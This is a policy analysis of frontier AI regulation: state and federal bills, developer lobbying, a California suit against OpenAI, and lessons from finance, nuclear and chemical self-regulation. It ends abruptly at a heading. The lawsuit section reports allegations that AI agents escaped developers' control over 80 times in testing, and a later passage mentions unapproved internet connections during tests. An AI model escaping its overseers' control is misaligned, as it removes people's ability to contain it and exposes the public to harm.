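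The amendments moved New York's act much closer to California's law, according to Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. They removed the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation by 90%. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* lists a few other differences between the two laws. For example, New York exempts universities engaged in research and covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state.

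Developers had good reason to want the two laws to match, since each difference means more work for their lawyers. A governor could sincerely want the same thing, so the amendments fit the industry's wishes but don't prove that the industry obtained them. They do show that influence over the first law can carry over to later ones. In December 2025, New York adopted most of the text California had enacted in September, so a concession that a developer had won in California could also apply in New York.

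Illinois has since become the third state with such a law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three laws as relying on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. It argues that this is the right way to begin because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, sees signs of a consensus around requiring developers to publish safety frameworks.

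The developers' largest effect on the law may be the requirement to have a safety framework, which they brought about partly by example. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks by the end of 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, so legislators could copy an existing kind of document. A company that already had a framework had little to fear from such a law, and a company without one could use the published frameworks as a template. The drawback is that legislators have mostly required developers to explain their own limits and have seldom set limits for them.

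The Carnegie Endowment instead attributes the shift in state bills from liability toward transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047. The two explanations are compatible, since the controversy made the stricter approach look politically risky and the companies' frameworks provided an alternative.

### What Congress has considered

Federal bills go further than the state laws, but none has passed. On 29 September 2026, the day of the Joint Commitment, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent. Under this procedure, a bill passes without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked the bill by objecting.

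According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have had to write safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would have had 30 days to report safety or security incidents, or 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

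The 45 days in Warner's bill end at "release", while the 30 days in Executive Order 14409 end when trusted partners get the model, which may be weeks before the public does. If "release" means the public launch, officials could get less notice under the bill than from a developer following the order, even though the bill's period is longer. But the bill would apply to every frontier developer, including those that now decline to participate.

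Cruz said that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that "independent judges" should have a role. He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. His complaint about authority has some merit, since in June the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models off the market without a hearing. Brian Schatz, a Democratic co-sponsor, asked whether companies preparing for the largest share offerings in history would put safety before their shareholders.

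A single objection shows little about how many senators supported the bill, or about developers' influence. Several other proposals were already waiting:

| Proposal | Main terms | State laws | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan (June 2026) | A national framework for AI | Would override certain state laws for three years | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Audits, incident reports and risk frameworks, with more duties for larger developers | Would set uniform national standards | Introduced in the House |
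| Draft by Senate negotiators (September 2026) | A duty of care, and federal power to block unsafe models | Would override state AI laws | Under negotiation in mid-September |
| Warner's bill (September 2026) | Access 45 days before release, and standards set by a new board | Cruz objected that federal standards must address them | Stopped by Cruz's objection |

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, Republicans Jay Obernolte of California and Scott Franklin of Florida introduced the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among the co-sponsors. The bill calls for independent audits, which California had dropped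 ten months earlier.

The Senate draft would be the biggest change, because it would let the federal government block a release by statute instead of improvising with export controls. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports the draft's terms, citing Reuters. Cruz was meanwhile negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but their talks had stalled by the end of September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Cruz as saying that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

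Other senators want stronger measures. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's kill switch bill or Bernie Sanders's call to ban superintelligence. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, favours mandatory testing before release on national security grounds. In September, he and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

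### What developers ask for, and what they spend

Developers now publicly ask for federal law. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the industry's warnings were growing more urgent but meeting political intransigence in Washington. In *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, Barmann (2026) noted in November that a comprehensive bill had not passed even though OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

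Companies that support "regulation" can mean quite different things by it, and their disagreements are usually about how to treat state law. In March 2025, OpenAI suggested to the White House that developers that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws a few months later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued against it in the New York Times and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

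A federal override of state laws is very valuable to a developer because it is one of the few ways to remove the threat of new state laws. Suppose a developer would spend 60 to comply with a federal law, and expects to spend 80 complying with state laws if there is no federal law. It should support a federal law that overrides the states, since that saves it 20. It should oppose the same law without an override if it would have to pay for both. A developer's support for a federal bill is therefore weak evidence of how much it wants to be regulated, unless the bill would leave state laws in place.

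Companies can also fight state laws in court. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. It also relayed reports that officials had edited Executive Order 14409 to address industry concerns.

OpenAI and Anthropic have quickly increased their spending on federal lobbying from a low base. Disclosure filings show that OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic spent $280,000 and $720,000. Each reported about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent around $24 million in 2024, but that covers all its lobbying, including on privacy and children's safety. These sums are small for companies of this size and exclude the larger amounts spent on elections.

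The political fund Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports national rules instead of state ones, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Legislators who write an AI bill now have to consider both funds, and the industry has no single position on regulation.

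A developer that gets its preferred terms from one party may find them hard to defend when the other takes over. Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, reported before the election that industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic-controlled Congress.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Older laws can also bind developers. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two provisions on its title page, and neither mentions AI. The state's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other provision lets public officials act against a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms the community.

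Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment without proper oversight, broke its own internal policies, and misled the public about its safeguards. He also alleges in the complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations yet. Barmann reported that OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

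The title page does not cite SB 53, although some of the allegations resemble conduct that SB 53 forbids, such as making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face fits that law less well, because SB 53 mostly defines critical safety incidents by death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the break-in caused no known injuries. The older laws may therefore cover conduct that SB 53 narrowly misses.

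They may also be more expensive to break. The Unfair Competition Law allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted each of 20,000 misled customers as a violation, the maximum would be $50 million, compared with SB 53's $1 million per violation. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) stresses the deception claim, which matters to any developer that publishes reassuring statements about its safety work.

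In October 2025 Bonta had agreed not to oppose OpenAI's corporate restructuring in return for commitments that included safety oversight, but that agreement did not prevent the suit. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the investigation, while Bonta complains of a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A company that wants credit for cooperating probably needs an early agreement with the regulator about what it will hand over.

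### How strong is the evidence of capture?

Most of the evidence concerns access and effort, which are easier to observe than results. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about how the industry influences policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, meaning that companies steer which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control of information. Seven cited industry figures' status among officials, and seven cited influence over the media.

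The experts worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. The interviews help identify where capture might occur, but they cannot establish how often these methods work, because they record what informed people believe and the researchers conducted them before any state had passed a frontier AI law.

Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. An official with that schedule would hear about compliance costs nearly every week but might go months without hearing from anyone harmed by a faulty system.

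Defenders of close contact reply that officials need developers' knowledge, and events in Washington in June 2026 support them. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, blamed the government's erratic controls partly on its failure to prepare or hire experts, and called the result "almost vibes-based". PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which relayed his remarks from Politico, also reported that companies were afraid to press the White House for answers in case they provoked export controls. That fear would be unusual if the industry had captured its regulators.

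But the need for knowledge justifies only some kinds of contact. To learn whether a safeguard works, officials need test results and access to engineers. They do not need a company's preferred wording on penalties, where it has an obvious interest and no special expertise. The changes in California and New York included some on which developers had relevant expertise and some on which they did not. A developer may well know better than a legislator whether 72 hours is long enough to understand an incident, but it has no such advantage in deciding whether a fine should be $1 million or $10 million.

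The removal of audits from SB 53 comes closest to a case in which industry influence deprived the public of a better option. Experts had looked favourably on outside assessment, the companies later accepted audits voluntarily, and a House bill now proposes to require them, but there is no proof of who had the audits removed from SB 53. The smaller fines in New York are a weaker case, because matching California's law had some public value. The EU code dropped a fixed security standard, which looks like a concession to developers, but a fixed standard can also go out of date.

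Developers have also lost several times. The EU kept its binding duties and outside evaluation, and three states passed laws despite industry pressure for a single federal rule. Developers appear to have pushed steadily for weaker terms rather than controlled the outcome.

### Safeguards

Publishing drafts is probably the easiest protection. Anyone can compare the EU's third draft with its final code and ask why the security standard changed. Only the government and a few companies can make that comparison for Executive Order 14409, because the White House never released the May draft. Publication has few drawbacks when a text contains no classified material, although it slows the work and may make officials more cautious about trying out ideas.

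Disclosing companies' requests would help more than disclosing their meetings, because a list of meetings doesn't show what a company asked for. Anthropic's influence over SB 1047 is well documented because its letter was public and Wiener acknowledged it. Legislators could require any company that proposes wording to publish it within, say, a week. Companies would probably make some requests by phone instead, but they could not easily send marked-up text that way.

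Independent experts help if officials have to explain why they rejected the experts' advice. California's experts worked in public, but no rule required lawmakers to explain why they removed the audits. The EU gave its experts a stronger role by letting them write the code, though they still had to write one that companies would sign.

Wei and colleagues recommend building up technical expertise in government and civil society, with independent sources of funding. Civil society groups need funding because taking part takes so much time. The first draft of the EU code was open for comment for about two weeks, and a small charity might have only one person to read all of it, while a large developer could give each chapter to a different specialist. Paying a few groups to take part, as some regulators do in hearings on electricity prices, would cost very little compared with what developers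 spend. The money should come from a public budget or a general levy, because a group that depends on one developer's donations may hesitate to criticise the rules that developer prefers.

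## What do other industries show about negotiating before designation?

Frontier AI regulation is too new to show how disputes over designation usually end, but finance, nuclear power and chemicals have longer records. One financial firm fought its designation in court, and another shrank until officials removed its designation. Nuclear operators and chemical companies set up their own oversight after serious accidents.

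### How the United States designates financial firms

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after several large firms that were not banks collapsed or needed rescue in the financial crisis. The Treasury secretary chairs the council, and its other members include federal and state regulators and an insurance expert, according to CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), a report by inspectors general.

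The council may designate a non-bank firm as systemically important if "material financial distress" at the firm could threaten US financial stability. The Federal Reserve then supervises the firm and holds it to stricter standards. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2016) listed four designated firms: the insurers AIG, Prudential Financial and MetLife, and General Electric's lending arm, GE Capital.

The Dodd-Frank Act gives a firm three main opportunities to object.

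| Opportunity | When | What the firm can argue | Who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing before the council | On request, within 30 days of notice of a proposed designation | The firm does not meet the test | MetLife, without success |
| Lawsuit | Within 30 days of notice of the final decision | The decision was "arbitrary and capricious" | MetLife, with success |
| Review by the council | At least once a year | The firm no longer meets the test | GE Capital, with success |

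In an emergency, the council can skip the advance notice, but it must tell the firm within 24 hours and offer a hearing afterwards. Anthropic had no such right when the Commerce Department imposed export controls in June 2026. The financial rule is a useful precedent because it lets officials act immediately without denying the company a hearing.

### MetLife went to court

MetLife argued against designation before the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2014 and lost. It sued on 13 January 2015, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, and won more than 14 months later, on 30 March 2016.

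The judge, Rosemary Collyer, found the council's process "fatally flawed" but did not decide that MetLife was safe. Simpson Thacher's *MetLife Wins Court Ruling Removing FSOC’s “Too-Big-to-Fail” Designation* (2016) explains that she agreed the council could designate a firm of MetLife's kind. The council had published guidance years earlier defining the terms in the legal test. According to Collyer (2016), in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, it then ignored two of its own definitions. In particular, it had not analysed how vulnerable MetLife was to financial distress, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016) reported.

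The council had also declined to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The judge reasoned that a council that ignores costs cannot know whether a designation does more harm than good, according to *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC* by Dechert, a law firm that supported MetLife's side in the case. The Trump administration dropped the government's appeal in January 2018, so no higher court ruled on that reasoning.

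MetLife could win by showing that the council had departed from its own guidance, because that guidance was published. If officials designate a developer's model under Executive Order 14409, the developer could not easily show that they departed from their standard, because the standard is secret. Early engagement might teach the developer something about the standard, but a private briefing would be less useful in court than a published document.

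### GE Capital changed its business

The council designated GE Capital in 2013, partly because the company relied on short-term wholesale funding, according to A&O Shearman's *US Financial Stability Oversight Council Votes to Rescind Designation of GE Capital* (2016). Lenders can stop renewing such loans at short notice, which may force a firm to sell assets quickly and push down their prices for other holders.

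Over the next three years, GE Capital sold about $272 billion of its business, according to Mondaq's *FSOC Rescinds Systemically Important Designation of GE Capital*. GE Capital asked the council to lift the designation on 31 March 2016, the day after MetLife's victory. The two sides met in April and May, and the council voted unanimously to lift it on 28 June, 89 days after the request. Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew called designation "a two-way process" in a statement quoted in FindKnowDo's *FSOC Rescinds "Systemically Important" Designation of GE Capital*.

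Hughes Hubbard's *A Retooled General Electric* (2016) presents the lawsuit and the restructuring as two effective ways out of designation. The restructuring was better for the public because it made GE Capital much less of a danger to the financial system, while MetLife's victory corrected the council's procedure without requiring MetLife to reduce any risk. However, General Electric also had commercial reasons to move out of lending, so the designation was not the only reason it restructured.

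GE Capital needed to know why the council had designated it in order to get the designation removed. The EU's reassessment procedure offers AI developers a similar option. Executive Order 14409 has no procedure for removing a designation, so a developer that made its model less capable of hacking would have to rely on officials' goodwill.

### The council's changing procedure

In 2019 the council adopted guidance that made designation harder. The council would first look for risky activities across the market, and designate an individual firm only if addressing those activities did not solve the problem. It also adopted a cost-benefit test, in line with the MetLife ruling. FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023), issued under President Biden, reversed both changes.

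On 25 March 2026, the council voted unanimously to propose returning to most of the 2019 approach, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) says the proposal would "lengthen and narrow the path to designation". The council was still finalising it in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring* (2026), an account of the council's next reported meeting, does not mention the guidance.

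The proposal includes an "off-ramp", which KPMG (2026) describes as a process for identifying steps a firm could take to address the risks it poses. A firm in GE Capital's position could then learn what to fix before the council designated it. Rasser called for something similar in AI after the June export controls. An off-ramp makes early engagement more valuable because both sides know what the talks are about, but it also lets a firm delay designation by promising changes it never completes.

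Firms may have little reason to negotiate before designation if they do not expect to be designated. CIGFO found that the council selected no company for designation between December 2019 and July 2024. The council's designations committee did not meet during that time, although its charter called for quarterly meetings. The inspectors general found no fault with the council's efforts to meet its legal duty, and other committees monitored risks. But a firm that studied this record would probably make few concessions, as the economic models of regulatory threat predict.

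### How far the financial cases apply to AI

Finance and frontier AI both have a few very large firms with specialised knowledge, so officials can study each firm closely but depend on it for information. One firm's failure can also hurt the others. In finance, the harm spreads directly, through loans and falling asset prices. An AI accident would hurt other developers mainly through public distrust and new rules, unless several companies relied on the same flawed system.

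Frontier AI changes much faster than insurance. Anthropic moved from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 within about three months of the June 2026 dispute, so a lawsuit as long as MetLife's would probably have ended after customers lost interest in the original model. An annual review would also come too late for many models.

Finance also has better measurements. Regulators could count the assets GE Capital sold and see how much it still borrowed. AI has no accepted measure of how much a safeguard reduces a model's danger. Commercial secrecy did not prevent review in the MetLife case, because the judge sealed the opinion for about a week while the parties worked out redactions. A court would find it harder to handle a classified benchmark that the developer may not see.

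### Nuclear power: self-regulation with a regulator behind it

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year to raise operating standards across the industry. Devanney, a blogger highly critical of government nuclear regulators, points out that no law required them to do so and that they pay for it themselves.

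Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team of experienced operators, including staff on loan from other utilities. The team usually spends about two weeks watching people work, reviewing records and looking for weaknesses. INPO grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5 and reports to the utility's senior managers. Chief executives also learn how other plants did, so a poor grade embarrasses a manager in front of peers. INPO does not publish the grades, which encourages staff to be frank but prevents the public from checking the grades.

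The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed and inspected plants before INPO existed and still does, and it can shut a plant down. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had by then twice shared its own assessment of a plant with the NRC. The NRC then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of INPO in 1994, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A utility that ignores INPO knows that the NRC may inspect it next and use its legal powers.

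Insurance also gives nuclear operators a financial reason to want each other inspected. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator buys private liability cover, and if an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute through what the NRC calls retrospective premiums. If an accident exceeded one operator's cover by $6 billion and 60 operators split the excess equally, each would pay $100 million, including those whose plants had no accident. The Act also caps total liability, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes, which weakens the incentive for the very worst accidents.

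In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) also connects INPO to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own. Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible to insure. So although the law doesn't require membership, anyone who wants to run a reactor almost has to join.

Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. That is plausible, but every operator joined, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so plants would probably have become safer even without INPO, though perhaps not by as much.

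The regulator and the institute now work closely together, which carries some risk of regulatory capture. They jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), an account of American nuclear safety for an international convention.

The government has also directed the regulator, the NRC, to overhaul its licensing rules to make them faster and more consistent. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) warned against harming public confidence in the commission's independence. If the overhaul also made the NRC less ready to act against a bad operator, INPO would lose some of its authority.

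### Could AI developers build their own INPO?

The strongest similarity between nuclear power and frontier AI is that companies in each industry share a reputation. Three Mile Island hurt every nuclear utility, and Trout expects an equivalent AI accident to damage the whole AI industry. Frontier AI also has even fewer companies than nuclear power had operators. Much of the expertise is inside those companies, so inspectors on loan from other developers would notice things that a generalist auditor might miss.

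But in AI, these inspectors would work for direct competitors. Government regulation limited competition between nuclear utilities, so a utility in Georgia lost little by helping one in Illinois run its reactor better. An AI developer that let a rival's engineers examine an unreleased model could lose its lead. Developers might accept inspectors who had left the industry, or staff who agreed not to return to a competitor for a year, though what they learned may still be valuable after that.

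Trout proposes that governments require insurance against catastrophic AI risks, in a way that leads a specialised insurer to form and cover the main developers. Ideally the developers would own it jointly, as the utilities own theirs. The insurer could monitor its customers, charge riskier ones more and refuse to cover the worst. Trout doubts that this would happen without a mandate, and acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced risk to win business or encouraged box-ticking. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which would presumably benefit from more demand for such insurance.

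Setting a fair insurance premium for AI developers would be difficult. Nuclear operators run similar reactors for decades and can measure radiation, equipment failures and unplanned shutdowns. AI developers change their models every few months and do not agree on how to count a near miss. A thief can also copy model weights to another country, which is not possible with a reactor.

INPO can improve a nuclear plant without publishing its inspection results, so secrecy is a smaller obstacle than it appears. But INPO's inspectors know the standards they apply, and the NRC can act on a bad report. AI inspectors without access to the classified benchmark could miss the capabilities that most worry the government, and the Joint Commitment has no equivalent of the NRC to act on its auditors' findings.

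### Chemicals: self-regulation without penalties

The American chemical industry also acted after an accident damaged its reputation. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies.

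In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes containing more than 100 management practices, and required every member to adopt it. Companies had to have programmes for tasks such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies, but each could choose its own targets. As King and Lenox point out, a company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste by using less paper in its offices.

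Companies assessed their own progress each year and sent the results, signed by the chief executive, to the association. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

### What King and Lenox found

King and Lenox tested whether this gentle approach worked, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Participation grew from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 by 1996. These firms owned about a third of the plants because they were larger than average.

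The plants had to report their toxic emissions to the US Environmental Protection Agency. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated each plant's expected emissions from its size and branch of the industry, then measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate. Finally, they compared the yearly improvement of members and non-members, allowing for differences such as firm size and how well known the company was.

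Members of Responsible Care polluted more than similar firms to begin with, and they improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler models they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm or plant with itself over time. This stricter method estimates the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left, so it provides little evidence about firms that were members throughout. The results therefore support the finding of no benefit better than the claim that Responsible Care made members worse.

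The study's models also explained only a small part of why some plants improved more than others, and members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported more carefully. The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members began improving faster, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, the programme may have done some good in a way its founders had not planned.

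### Later studies

Dirtier firms were more likely to join Responsible Care, so if members polluted more than non-members, the difference may have existed before they joined. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) accounted for this by using factors that helped predict which firms would join, such as whether a firm belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. They studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, and their conclusion was harsher than King and Lenox's. They found that membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants, while pollution across the whole sample was falling by 4 percent a year.

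The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, estimated in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) that participation in the programme prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69.3 percent reduction from an implied baseline of about 4.3. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15 percent of the same baseline. Both methods found fewer accidents, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Even the smaller estimate implied savings of $180 million a year.

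The programme may have done better on accidents than on gradual emissions because an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while emissions mostly harm other people. This suggests that AI developers' own programmes will work best against failures that hurt the developer, such as theft of its model weights, and worst against slow or scattered harms to outsiders.

Critics of the early programme often recommended outside checks. By 2002, Responsible Care had introduced a new management system and third-party verification of plant security, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The programme made third-party certification mandatory from 2005. *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect of certification on emissions at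 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Both studies could have missed small effects, especially on accidents, which are rare.

Certifying that a company has a management system does not necessarily make the company pollute less. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King says effective programmes also need outside pressure, either from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. Certification gave Responsible Care an outside check but did not provide a regulator ready to act on the result.

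### What AI can take from Responsible Care

Like the chemical companies after 2005, the six signatories of the Joint Commitment face outside checks but no set penalty for failure. If the auditors confirm only that the controls exist, the chemical studies give little reason to expect safer models. A count of failures, such as unapproved internet connections during tests, would give developers a number to reduce.

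Self-regulation should be somewhat easier in AI than it was in chemicals, because AI has fewer companies. About 1,500 chemical firms shared one reputation, and most stayed outside the programme. Six AI developers can watch one another more closely than the programme's 160 members could. Each also has more to lose from a scandal, because the public can name the leading AI companies. But King and Lenox note that antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement, and this could constrain the AI signatories too.

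Researchers could evaluate Responsible Care only because the law already required members and non-members to report emissions every year in the same units. AI has no comparable record. California's incident summaries will cover few events, and the results of classified testing will stay secret. To study the Joint Commitment the way King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, a researcher would also need figures from before September 2026, which developers did not collect in any common form.

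## How can a developer choose between early engagement, waiting and asking for law?

A developer deciding in December 2026 lacks the kind of record that researchers used to judge Responsible Care. It can negotiate privately with officials, work through an industry body, wait, or publicly support binding rules.

| Option | Possible gain | Main cost | Makes most sense when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private engagement | Early warning of officials' concerns, and a say in how they handle the company's model | Delay, staff time and exposure of secrets | Officials are likely to worry about the model soon |
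| Industry body | Shared costs and common technical standards | Slow progress, on terms the most reluctant member will accept | Every developer has the same technical problem |
| Waiting | The company keeps its secrets and its bargaining power | No early warning and little influence over the rules | The model is well below any likely threshold |
| Public support for law | Rules that bind rivals and that a court can review | Little control over the final text, and possibly a wait of years | The company already does most of what the law would require |

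Many of these options can be combined. Anthropic asked for binding regulation on the same day in June that it promised the government early access to its models. A developer can decline the unpublished US framework and offer to accept the same review under a statute that covers all developers, although officials may treat this as a refusal. Engagement and waiting conflict only when they concern the same subject. For example, a company could let CAISI test a model for biological risks but put off the NSA's cyber review until it had read the terms.

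An industry body suits technical questions on which members do not compete. Leading developers founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on evaluations, benchmarks and best practices, according to IAPP's *After White House announcement, top tech companies form AI partnership*. Such a group could agree on how to rate a jailbreak, but coordinating its members' release dates would risk breaking antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

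The legal protection for sharing information is also uncertain. Ropes & Gray noted that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may protect companies from antitrust and other claims when they share qualifying information about cyber threats. But Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that the law was due to expire in December. A developer should check whether Congress has renewed it before sending anything to competitors or the government's clearinghouse.

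The legal case for waiting is fairly good. Heath argued in Just Security that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit scheme that no statute authorizes. But the June 2026 export controls relied on existing statutes, and a developer can lose weeks of sales before a judge rules.

A developer that asks for law still needs a plan for its next model, because Congress is at an impasse and a statute may be months or years away.

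### How much delay is engagement worth?

A company that cares only about its release date can compare two delays. Engagement adds d days to the schedule, but it may reduce the delay the company expects from government intervention. Let p₀ be the chance of an intervention without engagement and L₀ its length in days, and let p₁ and L₁ be the same quantities with engagement. Engagement saves time only if

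d < p₀ × L₀ − p₁ × L₁

Suppose a developer faces a 30 percent chance of a 40-day delay if it stays away, and a 5 percent chance of an 18-day delay if it engages. The expected delays are 12 days and 0.9 days, and the difference of 11.1 days is the break-even point. The 18-day figure matches the time it took for the June order against Anthropic to be removed, but the other figures are invented.

In the sample release calendar for Executive Order 14409, government involvement added 40 days when each stage waited for the one before it, and 16 days when the developer ran stages in parallel. Neither plan saves time with these figures. The sequential plan would not save time even if an intervention were certain without engagement, because the developer would spend 40 days to avoid a 40-day delay and still face some risk of that delay. The parallel plan would save time if the chance of an intervention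 without engagement were above about 42 percent.

The parallel plan adds only 16 days because 14 of the review's 30 days overlap with outside testing that the developer would do anyway. If that testing took 19 days, the review would add 11 days, just under the break-even point. A 25-day review alongside 14 days of outside testing would also add 11 days.

Insurance Journal (2026) quotes David Sacks as calling the cut from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because developers could now comply "without delaying new model releases". That is true only for a company with at least 30 days of other work to do before its trusted partners get the model.

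Unplanned delays usually do more damage than planned ones, because customers may already depend on the product. If an unplanned day of delay does twice as much damage as a planned one, the break-even point doubles to 22.2 days and the parallel plan becomes worthwhile. Contracts can reduce this difference. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* advises business customers to specify in their contracts which side bears the burden if a government review delays a model.

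### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation's most serious omission is public safety. It counts every day of delay as a loss, even if hospitals and banks use that day to repair their systems.

Suppose a review has a 2 percent chance of catching a flaw that would cause $1 billion of damage to other people. The review is then worth $20 million to the public on average. The parallel plan adds 16 days of delay and saves an expected 11.1, so if each day costs the developer $1 million, the plan costs it a net $4.9 million. A developer that considered only its own schedule would decline the plan, although the public would lose about four times as much as the developer saved. Legal liability for the damage would make the developer take some of that loss into account.

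In this calculation, a given reduction in p₁ also counts the same however the developer achieves it. A developer can make an intervention less likely by fixing its model or by winning over the officials who would order one, but only fixing the model makes anyone safer.

Nobody knows the true probabilities. The government restricted both Anthropic and OpenAI in June after they had engaged, so a 5 percent risk may be far too low. At 25 percent, the break-even point falls from 11.1 days to 7.5. The calculation also leaves out the risk that secrets will leak and any precedent the company sets for its next model.

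### How the choice differs between developers

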